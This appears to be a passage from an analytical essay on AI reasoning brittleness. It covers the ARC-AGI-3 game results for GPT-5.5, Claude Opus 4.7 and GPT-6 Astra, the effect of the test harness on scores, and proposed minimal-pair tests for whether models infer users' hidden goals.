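ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a reason not to treat current failures as permanent. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. At least two people without special training solved each of the 135 games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In an analysis from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

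The foundation examined 160 records of play by the two models, including their written reasoning. The models often identified what individual actions did but failed to combine these observations. Opus 4.7 identified that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. Both models also misidentified new games as existing ones. GPT-5.5 identified one game as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, but the game was about combinations of keys.

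Some successes were misleading too. Opus 4.7 passed the first level of one game using the theory that clicking would teleport its character. The real method was to match shapes and push them, but the level was so simple that the wrong theory worked. Opus then applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck.

These errors fit both the recall and local-rules explanations well, and in May a supporter of either could have cited the scores as evidence of a deep limit. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard *harness* (the software that connects a model to the games). Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text.

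Scores rose from below 1% in about four months, which shows that the low scores were not a fixed limit of language models. The difference between the harnesses also suggests that many of the remaining failures came from how the software handled a long game rather than from an inability to work out the rules.

The scores aren't enough to tell whether Astra stopped mistaking new games for familiar ones, because a model can pass a level with a false theory, as Opus did. They also aren't enough to distinguish a general ability to learn new games from extensive practice on games like these. A better test of brittleness would be to change one rule in a game Astra has solved, keep the appearance the same, and check whether Astra notices. Its written reasoning would show whether it was still relying on the old rule.

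Progress on games doesn't guarantee progress in practical advice either. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness the writer thought had gone. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but the weakness is similar to failing the car-wash problem, where the model has to infer what the user's goal requires. If the impression is right, a newer model can become brittle again even as it scores higher on hard problems.

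Minimal pairs could test that complaint. In the July results on CORE-100, GPT-5.4 had lower selectivity than the older DeepSeek R1, so a newer model isn't always better. But those results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 still miss hidden constraints. To find out, researchers would have to test the newest models and older ones on the same unpublished pairs of the car-wash type.
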